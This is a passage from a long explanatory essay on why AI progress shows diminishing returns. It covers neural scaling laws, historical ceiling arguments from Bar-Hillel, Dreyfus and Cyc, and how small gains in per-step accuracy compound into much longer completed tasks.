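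If the system instead collects the same number of examples every year, as a fixed-size fleet of test cars would, 100 times the data takes 100 times as long. With *a* = 2, a system that reached 90% success after one year would not reach 99% until year 100.

*The shape of AGI*, a 2023 blog post, makes the same argument about computing power. It predicts that the computing power a given budget can buy, including gains from better algorithms, will grow tenfold every five to ten years. If usable data grew at that rate, gaining a nine would take 10 to 20 years with *a* = 2, and 25 to 50 years with *a* = 1.25. The total supply of computing power has lately grown much faster than that because companies have also been spending more.

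### Neural scaling laws

The most precise measurements of diminishing returns come from language models. These models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Researchers measure a model's errors by its average loss per token, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss on a token is one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, and two bits if the probability was one quarter.

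Neural scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as a power of each of three quantities: its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites an exponent of 0.076 for the number of parameters, the network's adjustable values. At that rate, a model with ten times as many parameters has 16% less loss, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many. Some loss always remains because nobody could predict text perfectly, and more careful versions of the laws describe only the loss above that minimum.

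Returns to computing power are lower still. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about OpenAI's GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern Branwen used a formula that relates loss, a measure of prediction error, to computing power with an exponent of 0.048. The formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 1.73 and predicts that a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing power would have a loss of 1.24, just over a quarter lower.

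The philosopher Toby Ord finds this "shockingly unimpressive". In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, he grants that scaling has clearly worked and that GPT-3 was much better than its predecessor. But he points out that companies draw their charts with computing power on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, shows accuracy on competition mathematics rising in a straight line, which would flatten on an ordinary scale.

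CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, projected what it would cost to improve AI-written programs through scaling alone. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%, and CSET projected 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. The failure rate would thus fall from 35% to 10%, or just over half a nine, for 100,000 times the money. The trillion-dollar figure was a fair estimate of the cost of scaling alone. It was a poor forecast of when programs would pass 90% of the time, because record pass rates were already above CSET's figures when it published them. People had found better ways to use the models they had.

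Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that a new OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes, and that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns. The economist Scott Sumner discussed the report in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns*. He had expected something like this, reasoning that a person who has absorbed ten well-chosen economics books wouldn't know even twice as much after reading 100 more.

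Gwern replied under the post that this was true but not news. Returns to data had diminished from the start, and companies had used the measured power laws to plan their models. A model that did worse than those laws predicted would be news, but the rumors were too vague to show whether that had happened. The training might have gone wrong, or the new models might have used only about ten times as much computing power as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. The new models might also have predicted text as well as expected without getting better at anything else, which would be worse news for anyone hoping for rapid gains.

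In a December 2024 comment quoted by Willison (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had. But developers could now also spend computing power after training, by letting a model work longer on each question, and he thought the overall curve might even have become steeper. The capability index that Wiblin describes began rising faster at about that time. A scaling law gives the returns to one way of improving a system. Progress can continue at the old rate if developers find a new way before the old one gets too expensive, though the law doesn't guarantee that they will.

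### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues proposed that scaling laws arise from a long tail of skills, in nearly the same way as the failure rates in the table above. They assume that predicting text takes many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, each of which a model either has or lacks. They also assume that models learn the most useful ones first, and that how often each is needed follows a power law. They call the skills quanta, by analogy with Max Planck's packets of energy, and the idea the quantization model.

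If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger can hold ten times as many skills. The loss above the minimum then falls as the number of parameters to the power −(*a*−1). If a network instead needs a certain number of examples to learn each skill, the loss falls with data to the power −(*a*−1)/*a*, the same exponent as before. In this model, overall loss can fall smoothly even though particular abilities appear suddenly, because it averages over many small jumps. *The shape of AGI* similarly argues that because a job involves many abilities, AI improves at it more gradually than at any one of them.

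To check that the mechanism works, the researchers built an artificial task out of 500 small puzzles. Each input contained 100 ones and zeros and a label naming the puzzle, and the answer was whether three particular digits, different for each puzzle, added up to an odd or an even number. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with *a* = 1.4. Small neural networks trained on this task showed a smooth power law overall, but the loss on any single puzzle stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but not that language works this way, since the researchers designed the data to have the right structure.

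For language, they used Pythia, a family of openly available models of different sizes, and measured the loss on about 10 million tokens. Across the six smaller models, the loss fell as the number of parameters raised to the power −0.083. They left out the largest model, which didn't fit the trend. If the quantization model is right, *a* should be about 1.08. To measure *a* separately, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped together those for which it seemed to use the same internal machinery. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which the model was continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell off roughly as a power law, with *a* at about 1.24.

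Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so 1.24 is compatible with 1.08. But cutting the removable part of the loss to a tenth takes about 150,000 times as much data if *a* = 1.24, and about 10 trillion times as much if *a* = 1.08. The result therefore mildly supports the theory but is too imprecise to predict how much data the last gains will require.

The results for individual tokens were less clear-cut than those for the puzzles. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it dropped at several. The researchers think this is because most predictions draw on several skills, which models acquire at different sizes. They admit that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn comes in separate pieces, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

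### What later tests found

Later work supports the claim that smooth averages hide sudden changes. In a 2026 study described in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Kangaslahti and colleagues split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had concealed.

The assumption that skills are independent has held up less well. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the quantization model for treating each skill as a separate addition and ignoring how skills build on one another. It adds that the skills researchers extract from models afterward often aren't ones a person would recognize. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, other studies have found that language models master component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and that broad training can supply the prerequisites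 for a narrow skill. If so, frequency alone doesn't determine the order in which models learn skills. A model may learn a rare skill early because it already has the component skills, or a common one late because it lacks one of them.

This changes how much work the tail takes, as well as the order of learning. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the benefit of larger networks well but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training. It proposes the Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another and, under common training methods, each takes about as long as the last, however rare it is. Longer training then reduces loss at the same rate as a larger network. With *a* = 2, cutting the removable loss to a tenth would take 10 times as much training instead of 100 times, and with *a* = 1.25 it would take 10,000 times instead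 of 100,000. The paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes how real models scale, but its finding suggests that a calculation based on frequency alone overestimates the work needed for the tail, at least in training time.

Other researchers have derived scaling laws without assuming separate skills. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from two measurable properties of text: how much easier the next token becomes to predict when a model sees more of the preceding text, and how quickly the relation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. From these it calculates how fast loss should fall with more data, and its prediction closely matches the experiments. In this account, returns diminish because the remaining clues are spread over longer stretches of text and are harder to detect. *From Zipf's Law to Neural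 Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, the observation that word frequencies roughly follow a power law, and derives scaling laws through a series of explicit assumptions about how vocabulary and information grow with the length of a text.

These theories differ on what models learn, but in all of them diminishing returns come from the data. Beren (2026), in *Whence the Fractals in our Stars*, concludes that scaling laws reveal little about neural networks as such, because natural data contain ever rarer features whatever system learns from them. If that is right, a better network design might reduce the work needed for each gain but would be unlikely to remove the long tail of rare features. We also can't tell from a scaling law whether skills transfer, because theories with separate skills and theories without them predict the same kind of curve.

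The supply of data also limits how long the yearly pace can last. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model to cases where text is scarce, and notes that training on the same text again doesn't create new rare skills. The number of skills a model can learn depends on both its size and the amount of unique text, so enlarging the model helps less when there is no new text. In the earlier example, the tenfold yearly growth would have to consist of new material for a system to gain a nine every two years.

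Gwern thought in 2024 that there was still plenty of text to train on. Published models had trained on a few million books, he noted, while Google Books held a few hundred million books' worth of text, and companies could also license archives or pay people to write. A hundredfold increase in text would cut the failure rate to 10% of what it was if *a* is 2, but only to 40% if *a* is 1.25.

### Are the last gains the most valuable?

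Loss and failure rates give every prediction or case the same weight. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argued that this hides the most important part of progress, because "the last bits are deepest". To make the case he described what a model learns as its loss falls, measured in bits per character of English text:

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: it guesses at random |
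| About 5 | Match the frequencies of letters and spaces |
| 3 to 4 | Spell words and use punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Tell which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Write sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Predict text as well as a person |

About 40% of the distance from random guessing to human level comes from learning how often each letter occurs, which takes no intelligence. The later gains are much smaller. Gwern imagined a sentence about a woman named Janelle who eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. A model that picks pronouns at random does one bit worse on that sentence than a model that understands them. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character, though any reader would notice the mistake. He thought that keeping track of whether a character in a story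 is alive or dead is worth ten-thousandths of a bit or less.

He compared this with human decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or climb stairs, and people differ mainly in how they handle rare choices, a single one of which can put a person in jail. Critics say that only real generalization and reasoning can solve the long tail of situations in language or driving. He replied that a model that does solve it must therefore have learned to generalize and reason.

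Gwern is right that a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in usefulness. Interconnects' *metaphors for what scaling may solve* makes the same point about hard problems, where the last few wrong tokens can decide whether the whole answer is correct. Levesque's numbers also illustrate it if we read them as the value of handling each case instead of the number of deaths. Nearly all the value then lies in the rarest cases, so a machine that looks almost finished is still barely useful. Diminishing returns in loss therefore don't imply diminishing returns in what people can do with the machine.

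But this doesn't reduce the computing needed to learn the last bits. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* raises the possibility that most of the abilities people want might depend on a final reduction in loss so small that researchers would struggle to measure it. A scaling law would then predict that models eventually gain those abilities, but only with more computing than anyone could ever supply. This objection matters more to people who firmly believe that the valuable skills come last.

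Gwern had listed similar doubts. Learning to reason from text might have required more text than exists, or models might have kept absorbing facts without learning anything deeper. He thought GPT-3 had largely resolved these doubts, because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. But he said he didn't know what the next large fall in loss would bring, and that as far as he knew, nobody else did either.

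Average loss is a poor guide to that question. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging over tokens discards useful information and that no simple formula fits how all tasks improve. It instead trains a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy on each task from its losses on individual tokens, and these forecasts are better than those from average loss. The human benchmark is uncertain too. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess upcoming letters and estimated from the results that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. At 1.3 bits, models would be much closer to human level than Gwern's figure of 0.7 suggests.

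Later progress also came partly from methods that Gwern's argument doesn't cover. Much of the improvement in the reasoning models of 2024 came from training and computing power applied after a model had learned to predict text. These models got better at mathematics and programming without first having to cut the last hundredths of a bit from their prediction error on ordinary prose. This supports Gwern's optimism about what language models could do but weakens his reason for it.

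The makeup of the last bits is still in dispute. Some are isolated facts, such as the phone number of a small shop, and learning one doesn't help with any other. Others depend on general abilities, such as working out who in a story knows about the murder. If the remainder is mostly isolated facts, the long-tail formula holds and each gain takes more work than the last, but few people would call a machine less than human for lacking them. If it depends mostly on general abilities, learning one of them should remove many rare failures together, and the formula overstates the work needed.

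## The ceiling view: why step-by-step fixes might stop short

A long tail makes each gain harder than the last, but enough data can still fix any particular failure. Some critics of AI go further and argue that a method can lack something that certain cases require, so it will keep failing at them however much data, computing power or effort people add. On this view, its success rate levels off at a ceiling that only a different method can raise.

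One of the earliest detailed arguments of this kind was about translation. In New York in January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University publicly demonstrated a program that translated Russian into English. The program had only 250 words and six grammar rules, but the demonstration led people to expect high-quality automatic translation soon, as Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. By the end of 1958, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on the problem full-time, at a cost of about $3 million a year.

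Those estimates come from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*. In 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. After visiting almost all the major American research groups in late 1958, he concluded that machine translation could be fully automatic or high quality, but not both. He wrote that the early programs had solved many problems, but "just the simplest ones".

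### The box in the pen

His main argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, a boy named John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or a playpen. Readers pick the playpen without thinking, because they know a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. He claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

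Bar-Hillel didn't think more context would help. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field of machine translation, had suggested that the meaning of any word becomes clear to someone who can see enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the text, but that Weaver was wrong to extend it to computers.

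When he put this to colleagues, they usually asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People also know more than any encyclopedia could list. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. People infer these facts when they need them instead of memorizing them, but nobody had made a serious proposal for getting a machine to draw the right inferences in the right circumstances.

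Such sentences might be rare, and he was ready to believe that a whole scientific article could contain none. But if they occurred at all, a translation service that promised human quality would need a person to check its output.

Bar-Hillel thought his colleagues underestimated the remaining work because they counted the possible translations a program had ruled out instead of the words it had left ambiguous. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions, since many of its words have several translations. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves three candidates for each of the other four, only 3^4 = 81 versions remain. The program has ruled out more than 99% of the versions, but a fifth of the words are still ambiguous. He called this a case of the "80% fallacy". He predicted both diminishing returns and a ceiling. The last 20% of the job would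 take many times the effort of the first 80%, he wrote, "with a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and said it seemed quite certain that the quality of fully automatic translation would never approach that of qualified human translators. He was wrong, at least for ordinary text in widely used languages. From about 1990, researchers built systems that learned from large collections of human translations, and around 2016 neural networks began to replace those systems. Today's language models usually translate "pen" correctly as a playpen in his toy box example. They are weaker in languages with little written material, and people still check translations of contracts and novels.

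He was right that the programs of 1960 lacked knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write it all down. Language models learn the relative sizes of boxes and pens from their training text. He also warned his colleagues not to expect much from statistics, but statistical methods turned out to be the ones that worked.

Other remarks of his have held up better. He doubted that machines would ever translate well consistently unless they could learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", and in 1962 he said the field probably needed a radical change of approach, which took decades to arrive. The ceiling he described may well have applied to the rule-based method, but it did not apply to machine translation as a whole.

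### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) extended the argument to the whole field. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess program that Simon wrote with two colleagues lost its last official game to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960.

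Dreyfus found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had followed the same pattern of dramatic early success on simple tasks and then unexpected difficulties. Two leading researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress toward flight to the moon. He asked whether AI was like an object approaching the speed of light, which finds each further gain in speed harder, or like the man in the tree. The first comparison matches the diminishing-returns view, and the second matches the ceiling view.

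Dreyfus later used the term "first-step fallacy", which he credited to Bar-Hillel, for inferring from an early success that a continuous path leads to the goal. The early success is only weak evidence of such a path, though the path may still exist. To argue for a ceiling, Dreyfus also needed to identify an obstacle that would stop progress.

Dreyfus looked for it in the way people think. A chess player whom Simon had recorded first noticed that one of his opponent's rooks was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Simon and his colleagues estimated that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before moving, so the player can't have found the rook by checking everything on the board. Dreyfus argued that people take in the whole position at the edge of their attention and zero in on what matters. Programs had to count out the possibilities one by one, and the number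 of possibilities grows exponentially with each move ahead.

He thought programs also lacked the human abilities to tell the essential from the inessential and to tolerate ambiguity. For example, a word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings depend on it in turn. A reader can leave them all a little vague at first and settle them together, but a computer that had to fix each meaning before using it could not fix any of them.

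From this Dreyfus predicted that digital computers would do well at rote tasks and at problems simple enough to calculate completely, such as tic-tac-toe. They would make only limited progress on chess and other formal problems too large to calculate completely. They would not be able to do everyday activities that depend on context at all, such as using language and recognizing distorted patterns. The researcher Paul Armer had said that even if machines had an upper limit, nobody had evidence that it was close. Dreyfus answered that "the boundary is near".

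Simon's chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, with a machine that relied heavily on counting out moves. Digital computers now also translate, read handwriting and answer riddles, all of which Dreyfus had said they could not do. He had conceded that progress might come from "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only existing model. Neural networks partly fit that description, because they are loosely based on the brain and work with vague similarities. But they run on digital computers, and he had said that such machines were by nature unable to cope with ambiguity.

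A more recent LessWrong post, *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, makes the same point about someone who thinks climbing Everest is a good start on a trip to the moon. One commenter replied that working on neighboring problems can be the right move, because it may reveal the key parts of the real problem. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is a good example. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 as a way to improve translation, the subject of their paper's main experiments, and it turned out to be useful for much more.

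### Cyc and the expected takeoff

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to build something close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed. In his project, Cyc, people wrote common-sense facts and rules by hand in formal logic, including things too obvious to appear in an ordinary encyclopedia. Lenat believed that machines learned slowly because they had so little knowledge. Once Cyc contained enough, he expected it to read ordinary text and learn mostly by itself.

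Cyc was a direct test of whether a system could reach general competence by accumulating one fact after another. At the end of the 1980s, it held about half a million entries. Its builders expected about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, they thought, letting the system learn would become more efficient than entering facts by hand. Lenat (1995) described the project as still "moving toward the transition point" and had very high hopes for the next ten years.

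In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described a company that was bringing Cyc to businesses. Cyc was helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. It was supposed to give a clear chain of reasoning for each choice, which is an advantage of a system built on logic. But the work involved adding new information to Cyc and building a new interface for doctors, so even then Cyc did not learn a new subject just by reading about it.

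Yuxi Liu's history of the project, quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), puts the final size at about 30 million assertions and the cost at $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is about $7 per assertion. The breakthrough that Lenat had repeatedly predicted never came. Liu writes in *Cyc* that there is no evidence of general intelligence in the system, and that the company's secrecy made this problem worse.

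The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc a magnificent experiment, though he never managed to use it. He thought it had at least shown the need to go beyond logic. Cyc never reached the 50 million entries planned for 1994, so a defender could object that nobody knows what would have happened at that size. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the team may not have counted entries and assertions in the same way. But the theory can't be tested if the takeoff is always placed at a size the system has not yet reached, and the predicted date had already slipped by decades.

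Some researchers still share Lenat's goal of building a comprehensive, multi-purpose store of knowledge, as Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*. Meanwhile, language models have learned a good deal of common sense by training on ordinary text, a method Lenat had rejected.

We can't tell from Cyc's record whether its method had a ceiling or whether success required far more entries than anyone had the resources to write. The two cases would have looked much the same to the people working on it.

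### Why early results don't reveal a ceiling

Suppose two systems each fail 40% of the time after one batch of data. After *n* batches, the first system's failure rate is 0.4/√*n*, which falls toward zero. The second's is 0.02 + 0.38/√*n*, which never falls below 2% because 2% of cases need something the system doesn't have. The last column of the table shows a third system, which has no ceiling but learns slightly more slowly than the first.

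| Batches of data (*n*) | No ceiling: 0.4/√*n* | Ceiling at 98%: 0.02 + 0.38/√*n* | Slower, no ceiling: 0.4/*n*^0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 21% | 21.4% |
| 16 | 10% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 100 | 4% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 1 million | 0.04% | 2.0% | 0.08% |

After 16 batches, the system with a ceiling is only 1.5 points behind the first one. On a 100-question test, chance alone typically moves a failure rate of 10% by about three points, so the test probably wouldn't detect the difference.

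A longer test would not solve the problem, because nobody knows in advance how fast a system without a ceiling should learn. For the first 16 batches, the slower system's results almost exactly match those of the system with a ceiling. By 10,000 batches its failure rate is about a quarter as high, but that takes 625 times as much data. After 16 batches, nobody can tell from the scores whether paying for the rest will help.

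Even a clear plateau can mislead. If 2% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a perfect system will appear to level off at 98%. Examining what the remaining failures have in common is more informative. Bar-Hillel did this with his toy box, and today's critics do something similar when they name an ingredient they think current systems lack.

### Today's missing ingredients

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but can fail on unfamiliar ones that a person would find easy. A child who has learned long multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length, but a network may have learned something that works only for the lengths it has seen. Training it on more examples would then extend that range without teaching it the general rule.

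In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus says he has spent his whole career arguing for combining neural networks with symbolic AI, in which machines manipulate explicit statements as Cyc did. Cyc had only the symbolic half, so its failure doesn't refute him. Recent progress is also hard to count for or against him, because many language models now write and run programs to check their own work, and programs are symbolic. If such systems keep improving, Marcus can say that they have adopted his remedy, while his opponents can say that the networks learned to use it without the redesign he wanted.

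Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, criticizes language models in particular. He argues that their errors accumulate over a long answer and that they learn too little about the physical world from text. He thinks machines also need to learn from video and other sensory data. The method used for text doesn't carry over easily to video, because a language model can give a probability to every possible next token from a fixed list, but nobody can list every possible next frame. If LeCun is right, the ceiling would be lowest for physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a model might do nearly all written work without reaching a ceiling.

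Another candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use. Developers usually train a language model, fix its parameters and then release it, so the work it does for customers doesn't change the network. Khoja and Hiscott thought only a breakthrough would close this gap.

To partly substitute for learning on the job, a model can keep written notes and reread them, and developers can include recent material when they train its successor. These methods work well for public knowledge, such as changes to a programming language, but less well for the habits of one office, which are in no training set and fill up the notes. A permanent employee gradually learns these habits and stops needing to look them up.

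A machine that could learn at work would still fall short if it learned too slowly. Suppose a person needs five or ten demonstrations of a new task and a machine needs 100 times as many. Someone would have to show the machine the task 500 to 1,000 times, and few employers would bother. Some past systems have had this weakness. AlphaStar, the program from Google's AI company DeepMind that reached the top level at StarCraft II, began by learning from 971,000 human games. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of nonstop play. Such slow learning does not limit how good a machine can get where data are plentiful, as in a game it can play against itself, but it may do so in a job where every example takes up a colleague's time.

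### A bet on ten tasks

Marcus and Miles Brundage turned part of this dispute into a bet, at 10:1 odds, on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage, an independent AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, was optimistic about progress. He wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks. Some are things competent people do, such as following the plot of a new film, writing a short biography without making anything up, and drafting a legal brief that cites only real cases. Another is writing more than 10,000 lines of working code. Three are far harder: producing a book, a screenplay and a scientific discovery worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar and a Nobel Prize, respectively.

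Several readers objected that these last three tasks are far beyond almost everyone's abilities. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so he can't win unless it succeeds at one or more of these three. Marcus could therefore win the bet even if AI matched ordinary professionals on all the other tasks, and his win would not show that AI had stopped short of human competence.

Another reader pointed out that the terms don't specify how often a machine must succeed, which matters a great deal in a dispute about reliability. A system that invents a case in 2% of its briefs has a 98% chance of passing if the judges ask for one brief, but only a 13% chance of producing 100 in a row without an invented case. The judges have broad discretion, so the result could depend on which test they choose.

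### Tasks outside any list

A separate argument is that even if machines master every task on a list, the world will still supply tasks outside it. Bar-Hillel's example of the endless facts about chairs is one version, and Dreyfus wrote of the "ill-structured and open-ended activities of daily life". Steve Newman gives a more practical version, a receding finish line in which solving one part of driving revealed the next.

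The argument works against a machine that has to learn every item separately, because it could never finish an infinite list, but it is much weaker against one with general abilities. A machine that can compare two numbers can answer all of Bar-Hillel's infinitely many questions about the chairs. People also have finite brains and face the same open-ended world, so the number of possible tasks can't by itself keep a machine below human level.

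The argument is stronger for tasks that did not exist when a machine was trained. Suppose that new kinds of work replace a tenth of a job each year, and that a machine with fixed parameters fails at half of the new work. After one year, it fails at 5% of the job. After five years, 41% of the work is new and the machine fails at about 20% of the job. If its makers replace it every year with a machine trained on the new work, failures never rise above 5%. The height of this apparent ceiling depends on how quickly machines can learn about changes.

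### Humans fail too, and missing ingredients can arrive

A ceiling below 100% may still be above human level, because people make mistakes too. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied to Dreyfus at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, where the section "Computers Can't Play Chess" is followed by one headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". Bar-Hillel had already allowed for human error. He explained that by 100% quality he meant the work of an average qualified translator, who sometimes makes mistakes. If people fail at 3% of cases in the earlier example, the system with a 98% ceiling overtakes them after about 1,450 batches of data.

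But a machine that fails only as often as a person still isn't a good replacement if its mistakes are of a different kind. Bar-Hillel warned against accepting smooth translations that were right about 95% of the time, because readers would have few clues about which 5% was wrong. He described such output as low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise". The same worry applies to a legal brief in which an invented case looks exactly like a real one.

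Critics have also pointed to abilities that AI systems lacked but later gained. Dreyfus quotes two pattern-recognition researchers, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who said that no program of the time could generate its own features, the properties it uses to tell one pattern from another. They could "barely guess" how to overcome this. Deep learning systems now routinely learn their own features. Neural networks in Go programs also pick out promising moves before the program searches through possible sequences of play, which is close to the ability that Dreyfus thought chess programs lacked.

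These successes make it unwise to assume that a missing ingredient will stay missing, but they are little help in predicting how long the next one will take. Learned features and enough world knowledge for translation both took about half a century to become widely useful, while reasoning models appeared only about 18 months after GPT-4. Cyc's takeoff had still not happened after 40 years. A list of past obstacles also tends to favor the optimists, because people remember the obstacles somebody overcame and stop discussing projects that failed.

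The trends that forecasters extrapolate already include the arrival of new methods, such as reasoning models, so someone can believe that every current method has a ceiling and still expect overall progress to continue. Suppose each new method halves the failure rate and then stops helping. If a new one arrives every two years, failures fall from 40% to 20%, 10% and 5% in six years, and the sequence as a whole has no ceiling. If the next method then takes 50 years to arrive, failures stay at 5% until it does.

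## The compounding view: small gains in accuracy make much longer tasks possible

If a system gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing *t* steps is *p*^*t*. At 99% accuracy per step, it would complete only about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99^100). In a 2023 debate at New York University, LeCun used this formula to argue that errors accumulate over a language model's long answers, and one of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". These models write one token at a time, each following from the ones before, so a long answer gives them many chances to go wrong.

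Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, made the same assumptions but solved the formula for task length. A system with step accuracy *p* can complete ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps at a required success rate of *s*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the required success rate is 50%, the system can complete about 7 steps at 90% step accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Each additional nine lets it complete tasks about ten times longer, though hardly anyone would notice the gain from 99% to 99.9% in a system that answers single questions.

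How fast the tasks lengthen depends on how the failure rate per step falls. The table shows the number of steps in a task that a system would complete half the time, for each of the four shapes of progress that start at 60% and 80%. Each score is treated as the system's accuracy on a single step.

| Year | Fixed yearly gain | Constant ratio | Ever slower, no limit | Ceiling at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
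| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 3 | No limit | 6.6 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 5 | No limit | 27 | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| 10 | No limit | 887 | 17 | 13.5 |

In the constant-ratio column, step accuracy rises only from 97.5% in year five to 99.92% in year ten, but the tasks become more than 30 times longer. On a test of single steps, progress would seem to have nearly stopped. Task length stops growing, however, if step accuracy stops improving. A system with a ceiling of 95% never gets much past 13 steps. The compounding view therefore depends on the failure rate continuing to fall by a roughly constant ratio.

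It also depends on the formula's assumptions that step accuracy stays the same throughout a task and that the system never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only for the calculation and then tested how real models behave.

### Adding up a list of numbers

The researchers designed a task that gave each model all the knowledge it needed and never required it to decide what to do next, so almost any failure would come from a mistake in carrying out the steps. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, it got one word and had to look up the number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

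The study tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Google's Gemma3, from 4 billion to 27 billion. The models were told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would have had a 50% chance of completing about 69.

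Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, even though most of the models could do a single turn almost perfectly. The benefit of size didn't seem to diminish, but the researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because each model family had at most four sizes.

The models also got worse at individual turns as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The decline could have come from either the growing length of the text or the models' own earlier mistakes in it. To find out which, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

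Both causes mattered. Even with a perfect record, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, though models with more than 200 billion parameters declined very little. Every model, including the largest, did worse as the record contained more wrong totals. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation will tend to continue a record full of errors with more errors. People, by contrast, usually get better at a task as they repeat it.

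Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped the models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their work didn't fully fix the problem.

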